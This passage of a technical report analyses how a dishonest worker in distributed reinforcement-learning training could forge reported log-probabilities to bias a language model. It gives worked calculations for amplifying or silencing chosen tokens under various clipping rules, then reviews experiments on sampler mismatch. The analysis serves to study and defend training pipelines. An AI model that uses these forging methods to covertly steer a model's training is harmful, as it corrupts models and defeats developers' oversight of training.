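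Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 40% of the time and by trial and error 40% of the time, both correctly, and is wrong the other 20% of the time. The old and current policies are the same, so the correct ratios are 1. A worker reports the algebraic answer's probability as 0.2 instead of 0.4, which doubles its weight. The table shows the result of one expected update with a step size of 1, again with a separate score for each answer.

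| | Algebra | Trial and error | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Honest report, with or without a baseline | 41.8% | 41.8% | 16.4% |
| Forged report, baseline of 0.8 | 43.6% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| Forged report, no baseline | 51.1% | 34.3% | 14.6% |

In both forged cases, algebra pulls ahead. Accuracy also rises slightly faster than with honest reports, so someone watching only accuracy would see nothing wrong.

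Ordinary training can widen a small lead like this. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a slightly more common style appears in more rollouts, gets more reinforcement, and becomes more common still. In the paper's idealized model, the correct style that starts with the highest probability ends up with all of it. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on unforged data, the diversity of its correct answers fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. So training may settle on one style even without forgery, and a forger would determine which one.

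The favored style's takeover would also be hard to undo. A style that has fallen to 1% of rollouts has only about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16, and d'Aliberti and colleagues show that its expected gradient shrinks along with its probability. If the false reports stop after the takeover, training with accurate log-probabilities will have few chances to bring the other style back.

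The forger needs to know which answers are right. Inflating the weight of an algebraic solution that contains a mistake makes the model avoid algebra, because the solution's advantage is negative. The forger also needs a group with both right and wrong answers. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero.

### Why the baseline stops being harmless

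The table's last two rows differ only in the baseline. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged when the reported log-probabilities are accurate, but when they are forged, the baseline determines whether trial and error becomes slightly more likely or much less likely.

The reason lies in the term that a constant baseline $b$ contributes to the expected update:

$$-b\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[c(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

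If $c$ has the same value for every response, as when $c = 1$, the expectation is zero. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so the pushes to make each of them more likely cancel on average. If some responses have a larger $c$ than others, a push toward those responses remains, and its size depends on $b$. Han and Hu identify the same failure in systems that limit their ratios, where adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update once the weight differs from the true ratio.

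*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) uses a thought experiment in which every answer earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, so the expected update should be zero. If the sampling and training probabilities differ and nothing corrects for the difference, the expected update is nonzero, which the paper calls drift. Exact importance ratios cancel the drift, but unevenly falsified log-probabilities bring it back, now pointing toward whatever the forger inflated.

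Using the group's mean reward as the baseline makes every advantage zero in Marek and Ryabinin's example, so the drift vanishes. But when rewards vary, the update still differs from the one computed from the true log-probabilities, as the row with a baseline of 0.8 shows.

The group mean protects even less with token-level ratios. Marek and Ryabinin observe that the advantages in a group sum to zero over whole responses but not at a given point in the text. The expected advantage is positive for a half-finished response that is going well and negative for one that already contains a mistake.

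Say the model has reached a promising point, with an average advantage of 0.5, and is equally likely to continue with "So" or "Thus". The choice makes no difference to the reward. With honest reports, the expected push on the log-odds between the two words is zero. If the worker doubles the weight of "So", the push is

$$0.5 \times \big(0.5 \times 2 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.5\big) = 0.125$$

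toward "So". The same forgery after a mistake would push the model away from the word. A worker can thus teach verbal habits that have nothing to do with solving the problem, provided it inflates the word mainly in responses that are going well.

### One large weight can drown out a batch

So far the calculations have concerned the average update. An inflated weight also makes individual updates noisier. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which for weights $w_1, \dots, w_B$ is

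$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $B$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Under conditions that Huang, Zhang and colleagues call mild (*Stable Asynchrony*, 2026), the variance of a weighted gradient estimate is about the variance of one sample's gradient divided by the effective sample size. Ratios computed from true log-probabilities also vary, but their average over the sampling policy is always 1 (*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

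Take a batch of 64 rollouts in which 63 have a weight of exactly 1.

| Weight of the remaining rollout | Effective sample size | Its share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 64.0 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 39.7 | 11% |
| 100 | 2.6 | 61% |

If one of 64 rollouts has a weight of 100 and the others have weights near 1, the update is about as noisy as one based on two or three rollouts. Deflating a rollout's weight to zero removes only that rollout from the update.

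Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rollouts keeps the total weight at one, but the inflated rollout still gets 61% of it, and each correctly reported rollout's share falls from 1.6% to 0.6%. A trainer can also scale the learning rate, as Huang and colleagues do, by the square root of the effective sample size relative to that of fresh data. In the example, this would cut the learning rate to about a fifth of its normal value if fresh data had equal weights. The update would be safer, but one false report would slow learning from everyone else's rollouts.

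### How the error grows with response length

The effect of a false report also depends on which ratio the trainer uses. The whole-response ratio is a product, so it multiplies the forging factors of all the tokens:

$$c_{\text{response}} = \prod_t c_t = \exp\Big(-\sum_t e_t\Big).$$

A length-normalized ratio depends only on the average error. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the table gives the factor by which false reports multiply the weights under each of the three kinds of ratio.

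| False reports | Token-level | Whole-response | Length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token 2.0 too low | 7.39 for that token, 1 for the others | 7.39 | 1.002 |
| Every token 0.01 too low | 1.01 | 22,026 | 1.01 |
| Every token 2.0 too low | 7.39 | more than $10^{868}$ | 7.39 |
| Every report set to 0, when the true average is −0.3 | each token's old probability | about $10^{-130}$ | 0.74 |

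With the whole-response ratio, a worker can greatly inflate a response's weight without any conspicuous lie. Understating every token's probability by 1% multiplies the weight by 22,026. A worker can also reduce the weight of a long response practically to zero by reporting a probability of 1 for every token, because the ratio's lower limit is the current policy's probability of the entire text, which is tiny for a long response.

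Small deliberate errors add up much faster than random ones. If random errors are independent and average zero, their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of tokens. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* derives this growth for log-ratios in general. Random errors of 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens typically sum to about 0.32, which changes the ratio by a factor of about 1.4. Deliberate errors of the same size all have the same sign, so they sum to 10. The paper also proposes a cumulative ratio, which multiplies the token ratios only up to the current position. With this ratio, a false report changes the weight of its own token and every later one, so earlier false reports affect more of the response.

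Length normalization makes a single false report almost harmless. To double the weights in a 1,000-token response by misreporting one token, a worker would have to understate that token's log-probability by 693. Zheng and colleagues, who proposed the length-normalized ratio, suggest that it tolerates numerical differences well enough for a trainer to use the sampling engine's likelihoods instead of recomputing them. Their argument holds for small, scattered errors, but length normalization does not reduce the effect of shifting every report in the response by the same amount. Understating each log-probability by 2.0 multiplies the weights by 7.39, and a trainer that has skipped recomputation has no values of its own to compare with the reports.

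## How much of the distortion do clipping and masking remove?

Most training systems limit the importance ratio, which limits the extra weight a forged log-probability can give a token. Most published limits are between 1.2 and 10 times the normal weight. But ordinary GRPO clipping has no upper limit for tokens in wrong answers, and the current default loss in prime-rl has none for unlikely tokens.

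Many of these rules also let a dishonest worker remove a correctly sampled token from the update by misreporting its probability, because a token drops out when its ratio leaves the allowed range. In some cases an error of less than 20% is enough.

The ranges below are calculated by assuming that each formula uses a denominator reported by the worker, although some of the systems don't. INTELLECT-2, for example, computed its own denominators, so no worker could exploit its rule by forging them.

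This section uses the example of a token with probability 0.4 under both the old and the current policy, so its true ratio is 1. Understating the old policy's probability raises the ratio, and overstating it lowers the ratio. The effective weight is the factor by which the trainer multiplies the token's gradient after applying its clipping or masking rule.

### Ordinary clipping depends on whether the answer was right

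GRPO takes its clipping rule from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For a token with ratio $r$ and advantage $A$, the trainer maximizes

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. When the clipped term is the smaller of the two, the expression no longer depends on the model's weights, so the token's gradient is zero. Guan and colleagues rewrite the rule as a switch that depends on the sign of the advantage. The effective weight is

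$$w = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } A > 0 \text{ and } r \le 1.2, \\ r & \text{if } A < 0 \text{ and } r \ge 0.8, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In a correct answer, where the advantage is positive, the worker can raise the example token's weight to at most 1.2, by reporting a probability of 0.333 instead of 0.4. If it reports a lower probability, the ratio exceeds 1.2 and the token drops out of the update.

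In a wrong answer, the weight has no upper limit. If the current policy gives a token a probability of 0.4, a worker that reports 0.004 gives it a weight of 100. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that PPO leaves the weight uncapped here to encourage large moves away from bad responses. The worker can also remove the token from the update by reporting more than 0.5, which takes the ratio below 0.8. This doesn't work if the current policy gives the token 0.8 or more, because the reported probability can't exceed 1 and so the ratio can't fall below the current probability.

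A worker can exploit the way clipping treats right and wrong answers differently, even if it doesn't know which answers are right. Suppose it subtracts 1.0 from every log-probability it reports, which multiplies every ratio by 2.72. If the ratios would otherwise be close to 1, clipping removes the tokens in right answers from the update, while the tokens in wrong answers get 2.72 times their normal weight.

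The effect depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose a policy chooses among complete answers, each with its own adjustable score, and gives the single right answer with probability $p$. With the mean reward as the baseline, the expected push toward the right answer is $p(1-p)$ with honest reports and $2.72\,p^2(1-p)$ with the shifted reports, a ratio of $2.72\,p$. If the model solves a problem half the time, it learns about 36% faster from this worker's rollouts than it would with honest reports. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, it learns at about 27% of the honest rate, because the rare successes carry most of the information and the trainer discards them.

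### INTELLECT-2's limit for wrong answers

The missing upper limit caused trouble even without forgery. While preparing INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues saw spikes in the loss and the gradient that led models to collapse, particularly larger ones. They traced many of the spikes to tokens in wrong answers with very large ratios. They therefore added an upper bound $\delta$:

$$\min\big(\min(r,\delta)\,A,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

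The run used $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 4$. The bound $\delta$ must exceed $1+\varepsilon$ so that the model can still move quickly away from bad answers, but it excludes ratios of a hundred or more. Jaghouar and colleagues report that training became significantly more stable.

The bound doesn't affect right answers. For wrong answers, the largest possible weight is 4. If the ratio is higher than that, the objective equals the constant $\delta A$, so the gradient is zero. With a reported denominator, the example token in a wrong answer would have a weight of 4 if the worker reported 0.1, and zero if it reported 0.004. A worker could then remove a token's gradient from a wrong answer by reporting a probability that is either too high or too low.

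The worker also can't set the weight precisely, because it sends its report before the trainer has finished updating the model and doesn't yet know the current probability that will go into the numerator. If it aims for a weight of exactly 4, any token that has since become more likely will exceed 4 and drop out. Subtracting 1.0 from every log-probability is safer, since most ratios then stay well below 4, and it still removes the right answers.

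### Capping the weight or capping the objective

Another approach is to keep every token and cap its weight. In truncated importance sampling, the trainer multiplies the ordinary gradient by the ratio or by a constant $C$, whichever is smaller:

$$\min(r, C)\; A\,\nabla \log \pi.$$

The trainer treats the capped ratio as a constant and differentiates only the log-probability. A token with a ratio of 100 and a cap of 2 therefore still contributes to the gradient, with a weight of 2. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) contrasts this with PPO, in which a clipped token has no reward gradient.

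*LlamaRL* (2025) describes an asynchronous training framework whose algorithm, AIPO, uses this form. The sampling machines send each token's probability to the trainer along with the text, so the denominator is a reported value, though the framework is meant for machines under a single controller. Caps from 2 to 10 generally worked well and relieved much of the instability in large runs. With a cap of 10, a worker could raise the example token to ten times its normal weight by reporting any probability of 0.04 or lower, whereas under INTELLECT-2's rule it would have to choose the value more carefully.

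An earlier version of the prime-rl documentation adopts AIPO but writes the cap into the objective, as $\min(r,\delta)\,A$. If software differentiates that expression as written, the result is different:

$$\nabla\big[\min(r,\delta)\,A\big] = \begin{cases} r\,A\,\nabla\log\pi & \text{if } r < \delta, \\ 0 & \text{if } r > \delta. \end{cases}$$

The gradient now vanishes above the cap for both right and wrong answers. Prime Intellect's formula doesn't show which version the software ran. The difference would matter to a forger, because severely understating a token's log-probability gives the token the greatest possible weight in one version and no weight in the other.

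The ms-swift library offers both behaviors as a setting. Its "truncate" option caps the weight at a threshold, and its "mask" option sets any weight above the threshold to zero. The default threshold is 2 for both. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two formulas and notes that both control noise in the gradient but reintroduce some bias.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, chose to keep the gradient after finding that dropping tokens harmed training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that GRPO failed to teach a model to reason at length, which the developers traced mainly to clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, had low probabilities in the base model. Their ratios rose quickly during training, so clipping removed them after the first of the 16 updates on each batch. The replacement, CISPO, caps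 the ratio as truncated importance sampling does and treats it as a constant. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, in half as many training steps.

CISPO's formula also allows a lower limit on the ratio, but MiniMax did not impose one in these experiments. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) sets the lower limit to zero, which has the same effect because ratios are never negative. Overstating the behavior-policy probability of a word whose current probability is 0.01 can therefore still remove almost all of that word's contribution to the update.

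MiniMax's finding suggests that a forger could do harm by causing ordinary clipping to remove chosen tokens. For example, it could understate the probability of "Wait" by a fifth wherever the word appears in a right answer, and clipping would then remove those tokens from the update. The damage would be smaller than in MiniMax's experiments, where clipping affected the whole batch, because a worker can remove tokens only from its own rollouts. A worker that supplies 5% of the data can withhold at most 5% of the examples of a word.

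### INTELLECT-3 removes tokens on both sides

INTELLECT-3's rule drops a token whenever the ratio leaves a fixed band:

$$w = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } 0.5 \le r \le 5, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rule doesn't depend on the advantage. Senghaas and colleagues preferred dropping tokens to capping their weights because a very large ratio makes the update noisy even after capping. They also discarded a whole rollout if any of its tokens had a ratio below 0.00001.

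If strangers had supplied the rollouts, a worker could have raised the example token's weight to 5 by reporting a probability of 0.08. It could also have removed the token by reporting a probability below 0.08 or above 0.8. Reporting too high a probability can remove a token only if the token's current probability is below 0.5.

An overstated log-probability can trigger the rule that discards the whole rollout only at an unusual token, one to which the current policy gives a probability below 0.00001. The problem is much bigger if the trainer fails to reject positive log-probabilities. A report of +11 for the example token then gives a ratio of about 0.000007, which is low enough to discard the entire response.

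A response removed this way still affects training, unlike one that was never submitted, because its reward counts toward the group's mean. Suppose four responses to a problem have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the worker could replace the right answer with another wrong one, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. If the worker instead submits the right answer with log-probabilities that push its tokens out of the band, the three wrong answers keep their advantages of −0.25. Training then makes the wrong answers less likely without directly making the right one more likely.

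### A small error can remove a whole response

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) applies PPO's clipping to one length-normalized ratio for the whole response. With the narrow limits that Hugging Face gives for reproducing the method, clipping caps a right answer's weight at 1.0004 but sets no upper limit on a wrong answer's.

A single false report barely amplifies a response, but it can remove its gradient entirely. In a right answer of 1,000 tokens with an honest ratio of 1, every token loses its gradient if the reported log-probabilities are about 0.4 too low in total. A worker can achieve this by reporting two-thirds of the true probability for one token. For a wrong answer, the log-probabilities need to be about 0.3 too high in total, which a worker could achieve by reporting a probability of 0.54 for the example token.

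Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) greatly limits how a forger can distort training. As described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it applies no ratio to responses with positive rewards and limits the ratio to between 0 and 1 for those with negative rewards. Forged log-probabilities therefore can't change the weight of a rewarded response or raise any response above its normal weight. A worker can still reduce the penalty on a bad response by overstating its probability. Because TOPR uses the ratio for the whole response, overstating each of 1,000 log-probabilities by 0.01 reduces a weight of 1 to about 0.00005.

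The optional filter in ms-swift, which comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, can similarly shield a bad answer from being penalized if the old log-probabilities are overstated. It drops a response with a negative advantage if the old log-probabilities exceed the current ones by more than a threshold $\tau$ on average. Log-probabilities cannot exceed 0, which limits how large this difference can be. If the current ones average −0.3, reporting 0 for every token produces a difference of only 0.3, so a threshold above 0.3 would keep the response from being dropped.

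### Limits that depend on the token's probability

A fixed limit on the ratio treats common and rare tokens alike, although the same numerical disturbance shifts the ratio of a rare token much more. In September 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed calibrated importance sampling, whose cap tightens as the model becomes more certain:

$$w = \min\big(k,\ 1 + 2.3\,\max(1-p,\ 0.005)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability under the old model weights, computed with the training software, and $k$ is $p$ divided by the sampling engine's probability. The cap is about 1.01 for a token with a probability near 1, 2.38 for the example token and nearly 3.3 for a very unlikely one. The trainer treats each token's weight as a constant, so a token whose weight exceeds the cap still contributes a gradient. A forger can't raise the cap, because the trainer computes $p$ itself.

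The cap is strictest for tokens that were almost certain, where a forger has least to gain. The push on a token's own score is proportional to $1-p$, so amplifying these tokens changes little. For tokens with $p$ below 0.565, the cap is looser than a fixed limit of 2.

Yu and colleagues set no lower limit on the weights, and their experiments suggest that adding one to defend against overstatement would harm training. When they raised small weights to at least $(1+p)/2$, a small mixture-of-experts model's average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 6.0%, below the 28.9% it had before training.

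Another family of rules limits the change in probability instead of the ratio. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) argues that ratio limits are too strict for rare tokens and too lax for common ones. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 is a ratio of 10, yet it hardly changes what the model writes. DPPO, introduced in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), therefore drops a token only if the policy as a whole has moved too far, and it never blocks an update that brings the ratio back toward one. A forger could exploit this exception by understating the probability of a token in a wrong answer. The ratio is then above one and the update lowers it, so DPPO always keeps the token and puts no limit on its weight.

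The default IPO loss in prime-rl closes this gap for likely tokens by applying its limit in both directions. It drops a token from the reward term if the current and old probabilities differ by more than 0.1, so the lowest probability a worker can report for the example token without the token being dropped is 0.3, which gives a weight of 1.33. But the documented formula doesn't cap the ratio. If a token's current probability is 0.05, any lower report is within the limit, and a report of 0.00001 gives a weight of 5,000.

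The rule that drops tokens doesn't apply to the penalty term in the same loss. This term equals $b(\log r)^2$, with $b = 0.001$ by default, and pulls the current probability toward the reported one with a strength of $2b\,|\log r|$. Suppose a worker reports −1,000 as the log-probability of the example token in a right answer. The current and reported probabilities then differ by about 0.4, so the rule removes the token's reward term. The penalty still pushes the token down with a strength of about 2, more than the upward push of 0.75 that the reward term would have given it if its answer were the only right one in a group of four.

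A false report can therefore make a rewarded token less likely, which it can't do through the importance ratio alone. But the attack needs an absurdly low log-probability. A trainer could prevent it by rejecting values below −20, because the penalty's push at −20 is only 0.04. Prime Intellect's formula doesn't include such a check, although the software might perform one elsewhere.

### The range of weights under each rule

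The table applies when the worker reports the denominator and the trainer rejects log-probabilities above zero. A token is "silenced" if its weight in the reward term is exactly zero. Where the entry is "no", overstating the log-probability can still reduce the weight to the token's probability.

| Rule | Greatest weight | Can a worker silence a token? |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Unlimited | No |
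| PPO/GRPO, right answers | 1.2 | Yes, by understating |
| PPO/GRPO, wrong answers | Unlimited | Yes, by overstating |
| INTELLECT-2, right answers | 1.2 | Yes, by understating |
| INTELLECT-2, wrong answers | 4 | Yes, in either direction |
| Truncated sampling and AIPO, cap as a constant | The cap, usually 2 to 10 | No |
| AIPO, cap differentiated | The cap | Yes, by understating |
| CISPO | The cap | No |
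| INTELLECT-3 | 5 | Yes, in either direction |
| GSPO, right answers | 1.0004 | Yes, the whole response, by understating |
| GSPO, wrong answers | Unlimited | Yes, the whole response, by overstating |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 1.01 to 3.3 | No |
| prime-rl's IPO, probability above 0.1 | $\pi/(\pi-0.1)$ | Yes, by understating, or by overstating if below 0.9 |
| prime-rl's IPO, probability of 0.1 or less | Unlimited | Yes, by overstating |

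Thinking Machines' *importance sampling*, a documentation page for the company's training service, gives a loss that matches the row without a limit. It multiplies the advantage by the plain ratio, using the log-probabilities recorded during sampling. In calibrated importance sampling, the weight corrects only for differences between the two engines. The trainer multiplies this weight by a second ratio, which accounts for the model's own updates and uses two probabilities that the trainer computes itself.

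The table also shows that a stricter limit isn't always safer, because it can reduce amplification while making removal easier. In a right answer, GSPO allows almost no amplification, but one modest error can remove the whole response. INTELLECT-3 allows a weight of up to 5, but a worker can remove a token by understating only if it reports less than a fifth of the token's true probability. Capping the weight while keeping the gradient avoids this trade-off for understatement, since understating no longer removes tokens, but a worker can then reach the cap on every token without risk of overshooting.

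The developers chose these limits to stabilize training on honest data. *LlamaRL* presents its cap as a remedy for sudden or gradual drops in performance, and Senghaas and colleagues adopted masking to handle the mismatch between engines. In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *prime-rl gets an Algorithms layer* described the loss function as mostly a correction for lag and that mismatch. A loose limit does little harm there, since few honest tokens come near it. But a forger can bring thousands of tokens close to the limit at once and select them by their content.

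### How much of the gradient a forger can control

Suppose a worker supplies a fraction $f$ of the tokens in a batch and gives each of them a weight of $W$, while all other tokens have a weight of 1. Its share of the total weight is

$$\frac{fW}{fW + 1 - f}.$$

If the worker supplies 5% of the tokens at a weight of 4, its share of the total is 0.2 / 1.15, or 17%. The share rises to 21% at a weight of 5 and 34% at a weight of 10. To control half of the total at weight $W$, the worker needs $1/(W+1)$ of the tokens, which is 20% for a weight of 4 and 9% for a weight of 10.

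This is an upper bound on the worker's share of the gradient if all tokens have gradients of the same size before weighting. INTELLECT-2's rule would keep the share lower, because only tokens in wrong answers can reach a weight of 4. If half of the worker's tokens were in right answers, where the limit is 1.2, its average weight would be at most 2.6 and its share at most 12%. But a worker could exceed the formula's bound by concentrating on unlikely tokens, which tend to have larger gradients, or on responses with large advantages.

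The formula also adds up the sizes of the gradients and ignores their directions. Honest gradients partly cancel because they come from different problems and from both right and wrong answers. If 95 honest gradients of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 10. Five forged gradients of length 1, each with a weight of 4 and all pointing the same way, have a sum of length 20. This example is close to the worst case, since honest gradients must have some direction in common for the model to learn anything. Still, a worker with 17% of the total weight could have considerably more than 17% of the influence on the direction of the update.

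Most trainers also clip the gradient norm. They add up the gradients of all tokens and shrink the result if its length exceeds a threshold. INTELLECT-2 used a threshold of 0.1. Jaghouar and colleagues found that thresholds of 0.05 to 0.1 delayed the growth of gradients in large models but didn't eliminate the instability.

Norm clipping limits how far a forged batch can move the model in one step, which matters most under rules that leave some weights unlimited. It doesn't change the direction of the step or the forger's share of it. Suppose the clipping threshold is 0.1, the honest tokens contribute a gradient of length 0.1, and a forged token adds one of length 9.9 in the same direction. The trainer shrinks the total from 10 to 0.1, of which the honest tokens contribute only 0.001. The step is the same length as it would have been without the forgery, but 99% of it comes from one token.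 A trainer could avoid this by clipping each worker's gradient before summing them, but it would have to compute each of those gradients separately.

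## What do experiments show about training with wrong ratios?

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with deliberately false log-probabilities, so the effects in the last two sections have only been calculated. The closest evidence from language models is about accidental errors, which occur when the sampling and training software compute different probabilities for the same token. Most of these errors are tiny, but they can still ruin a training run. Deliberate errors have been studied in classical off-policy evaluation, where carefully chosen changes to the data do far more damage than random changes of the same size.

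In attack experiments on decentralized training, attackers have changed the text of the rollouts rather than the log-probabilities. In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), for example, malicious participants supplied a quarter of the completions and tried to plant their own content in the other participants' models.

### Training with an exactly matched sampler

In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training-inference mismatch alone can cause a collapse. They built a sampling engine, VeXact, that runs the same model code as the training software and does its arithmetic in the same order, so both compute exactly the same log-probabilities. They compared it with vLLM under otherwise identical settings.

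The first comparison used REINFORCE, with one update per batch and no importance ratio. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534, which shows that the mismatch alone was enough to cause the decline.

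Most of the errors behind such failures are small. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the log-probabilities differed only slightly per token on average, but a few tokens differed by almost 1.0, enough to change a ratio by a factor of about 2.7.

Zhong, Ling and colleagues also trained this smaller model with GRPO, using three different denominators:

| Denominator | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Identical in both engines (VeXact) | Stayed around 0.93 |
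| Recomputed by the trainer, with vLLM sampling | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then fell to almost zero after step 1,665 |
| Reported by vLLM | Fell to about 0.4 |

The last row shows that wrong denominators can't explain all of these failures. vLLM reported the probabilities with which it had drawn the tokens, so the denominators were right, but training still deteriorated. Zhong, Ling and colleagues explain that the trainer improves the model as it runs in the trainer's own software, and some of that improvement doesn't carry over to vLLM. In a ten-step test, 17.3% of the tokens' log-probabilities moved in the wrong direction given the sign of their advantage, compared with none when VeXact was used.

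The best correction in these experiments capped the weights of individual tokens and dropped responses whose accumulated discrepancy was too large. It did not require matching software, and its reward curve closely followed that of VeXact, the exact reference. Without VeXact for comparison, a developer would have to set the thresholds largely by trial and error.

*QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the mismatch by running the trainer's forward pass in the same low-precision arithmetic as the sampler. Using low precision only in the sampler made sampling faster but lowered a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 52.1 with BF16 to 45.7. When the trainer used it too, the score rose to 51.2. The method also includes a new clipping rule, so the matched arithmetic may not account for the whole gain.

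### Larger errors and different corrections

Marek and Ryabinin deliberately created a mismatch by adding a fixed random offset to the sampler's weights. The log-probabilities were still correct, because they were computed with the altered weights. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target.

Larger errors made training collapse earlier. At the three noise levels tested, from smallest to largest, DPPO failed at about steps 160, 80 and 20. Truncated importance sampling survived the smallest noise level but failed at about steps 180 and 40 at the two larger ones. Only methods that included score centering stayed stable at the largest noise level. Score centering cancels the drift described earlier by subtracting, at each position, the average gradient under the sampler's probabilities. In practice it needs the sampler's 128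 highest log-probabilities at every position, which would give a dishonest worker many more numbers to falsify.

The same pattern appeared in a 30-billion-parameter model. With an FP8 sampler, training without correction was stable and reached 58% accuracy. When the sampler also stored its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a 4-bit format, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. Under the harshest setting, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%.

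Li, Zhou and Lan found that the best correction depends on the source of the error. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown for 40 steps. Its accuracy started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% without a mismatch. In the table, the quantized sampler ran in FP8, and the stale sampler ran in BF16 but kept its initial weights throughout.

| Correction | Accuracy, quantized sampler | Accuracy, stale sampler |
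|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling, ratio capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| PPO, dividing by the trainer's probabilities before each batch | 26.2% | 0.0% |

The stale column shows how much a truthful ratio can help, since training without one ended at 0.2%. The PPO runs used a denominator much like INTELLECT-2's, computed with newer weights than the sampler's, and did no better than training with no ratio. INTELLECT-2 trained successfully this way, but its workers kept receiving new weights, while this sampler never did. The PPO runs also made four updates per batch, while the others made one, so the denominator may not fully explain their poor result.

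Correct ratios stop helping once they become too uneven. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a stale sampler, the effective sample size fell below half the batch size at step 11. Accuracy with capped importance sampling then collapsed, ending at 0.5%, compared with 33.4% before training. When the trainer sent the sampler new weights each time the effective sample size fell below half the batch size, accuracy averaged 36.6%. A method that combined this refresh with clipping and centering reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% without a mismatch.

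### Experiments that changed the ratio itself

Some experiments changed the ratio but not the sampler, which is closer to what a forger does. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, replaced every ratio in GRPO's gradient with 1 but kept the clipping decisions that the true ratios produced. A 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, with two updates per batch, trained as stably as it did with the true ratios and learned only slightly less well. When they kept the ratios and removed clipping, training became unstable.

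With so few updates per batch, true ratios stay near 1, so the experiment shows that small errors in the weight do little harm. It doesn't test a weight of 4 or 100. It also doesn't test how a forged log-probability changes which tokens clipping removes, because Zhang, Kim and colleagues left the clipping decisions unchanged.

Small errors can do harm if they are all in the same direction. Yu and colleagues tried a version of their calibrated cap that was extremely tight for near-certain tokens. It cut off rounding errors that raised the ratio and left those that lowered it. The errors were about half a percent, yet average accuracy ended at 29.0% instead of 34.8%. However, the tight cap affected every rollout in the batch, which a single worker can't do.

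Software also misreports log-probabilities by accident. According to vLLM's *v1 guide*, the engine by default returns log-probabilities from before it applies temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the worker samples at a temperature of 0.5, the tokens are actually sampled with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06. A trainer that uses the default values gives the common token 1.18 times its proper weight and the rare one 0.29 times.

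*vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes moving PipelineRL, an asynchronous training system, to the new engine. The developers had to correct the log-probabilities, but training matched runs on the old engine only after they also fixed the default settings, the loading of new weights during generation, and the precision of the model's final layer. It is therefore unclear how much of the mismatch the wrong log-probabilities caused.

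In the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a developer using prime-rl describes worse training after upgrading vLLM. The developer saw no apparent difference in reward from a related error, exporting log-probabilities from before the sampler discarded unlikely tokens. If the sampler discards very little, the log-probabilities before and after this step are almost the same.

### Wrong ratios or updates that are too large?

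Researchers disagree about why these runs collapse. VeXact's success suggests that the mismatch causes the collapse, but Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that the mismatch is an optimization problem. Their 4-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 300, just as the gap between the two engines' probabilities widened. With most forms of importance sampling, the model collapsed later but more completely than without correction. Only token-level importance sampling with capped ratios prevented the collapse.

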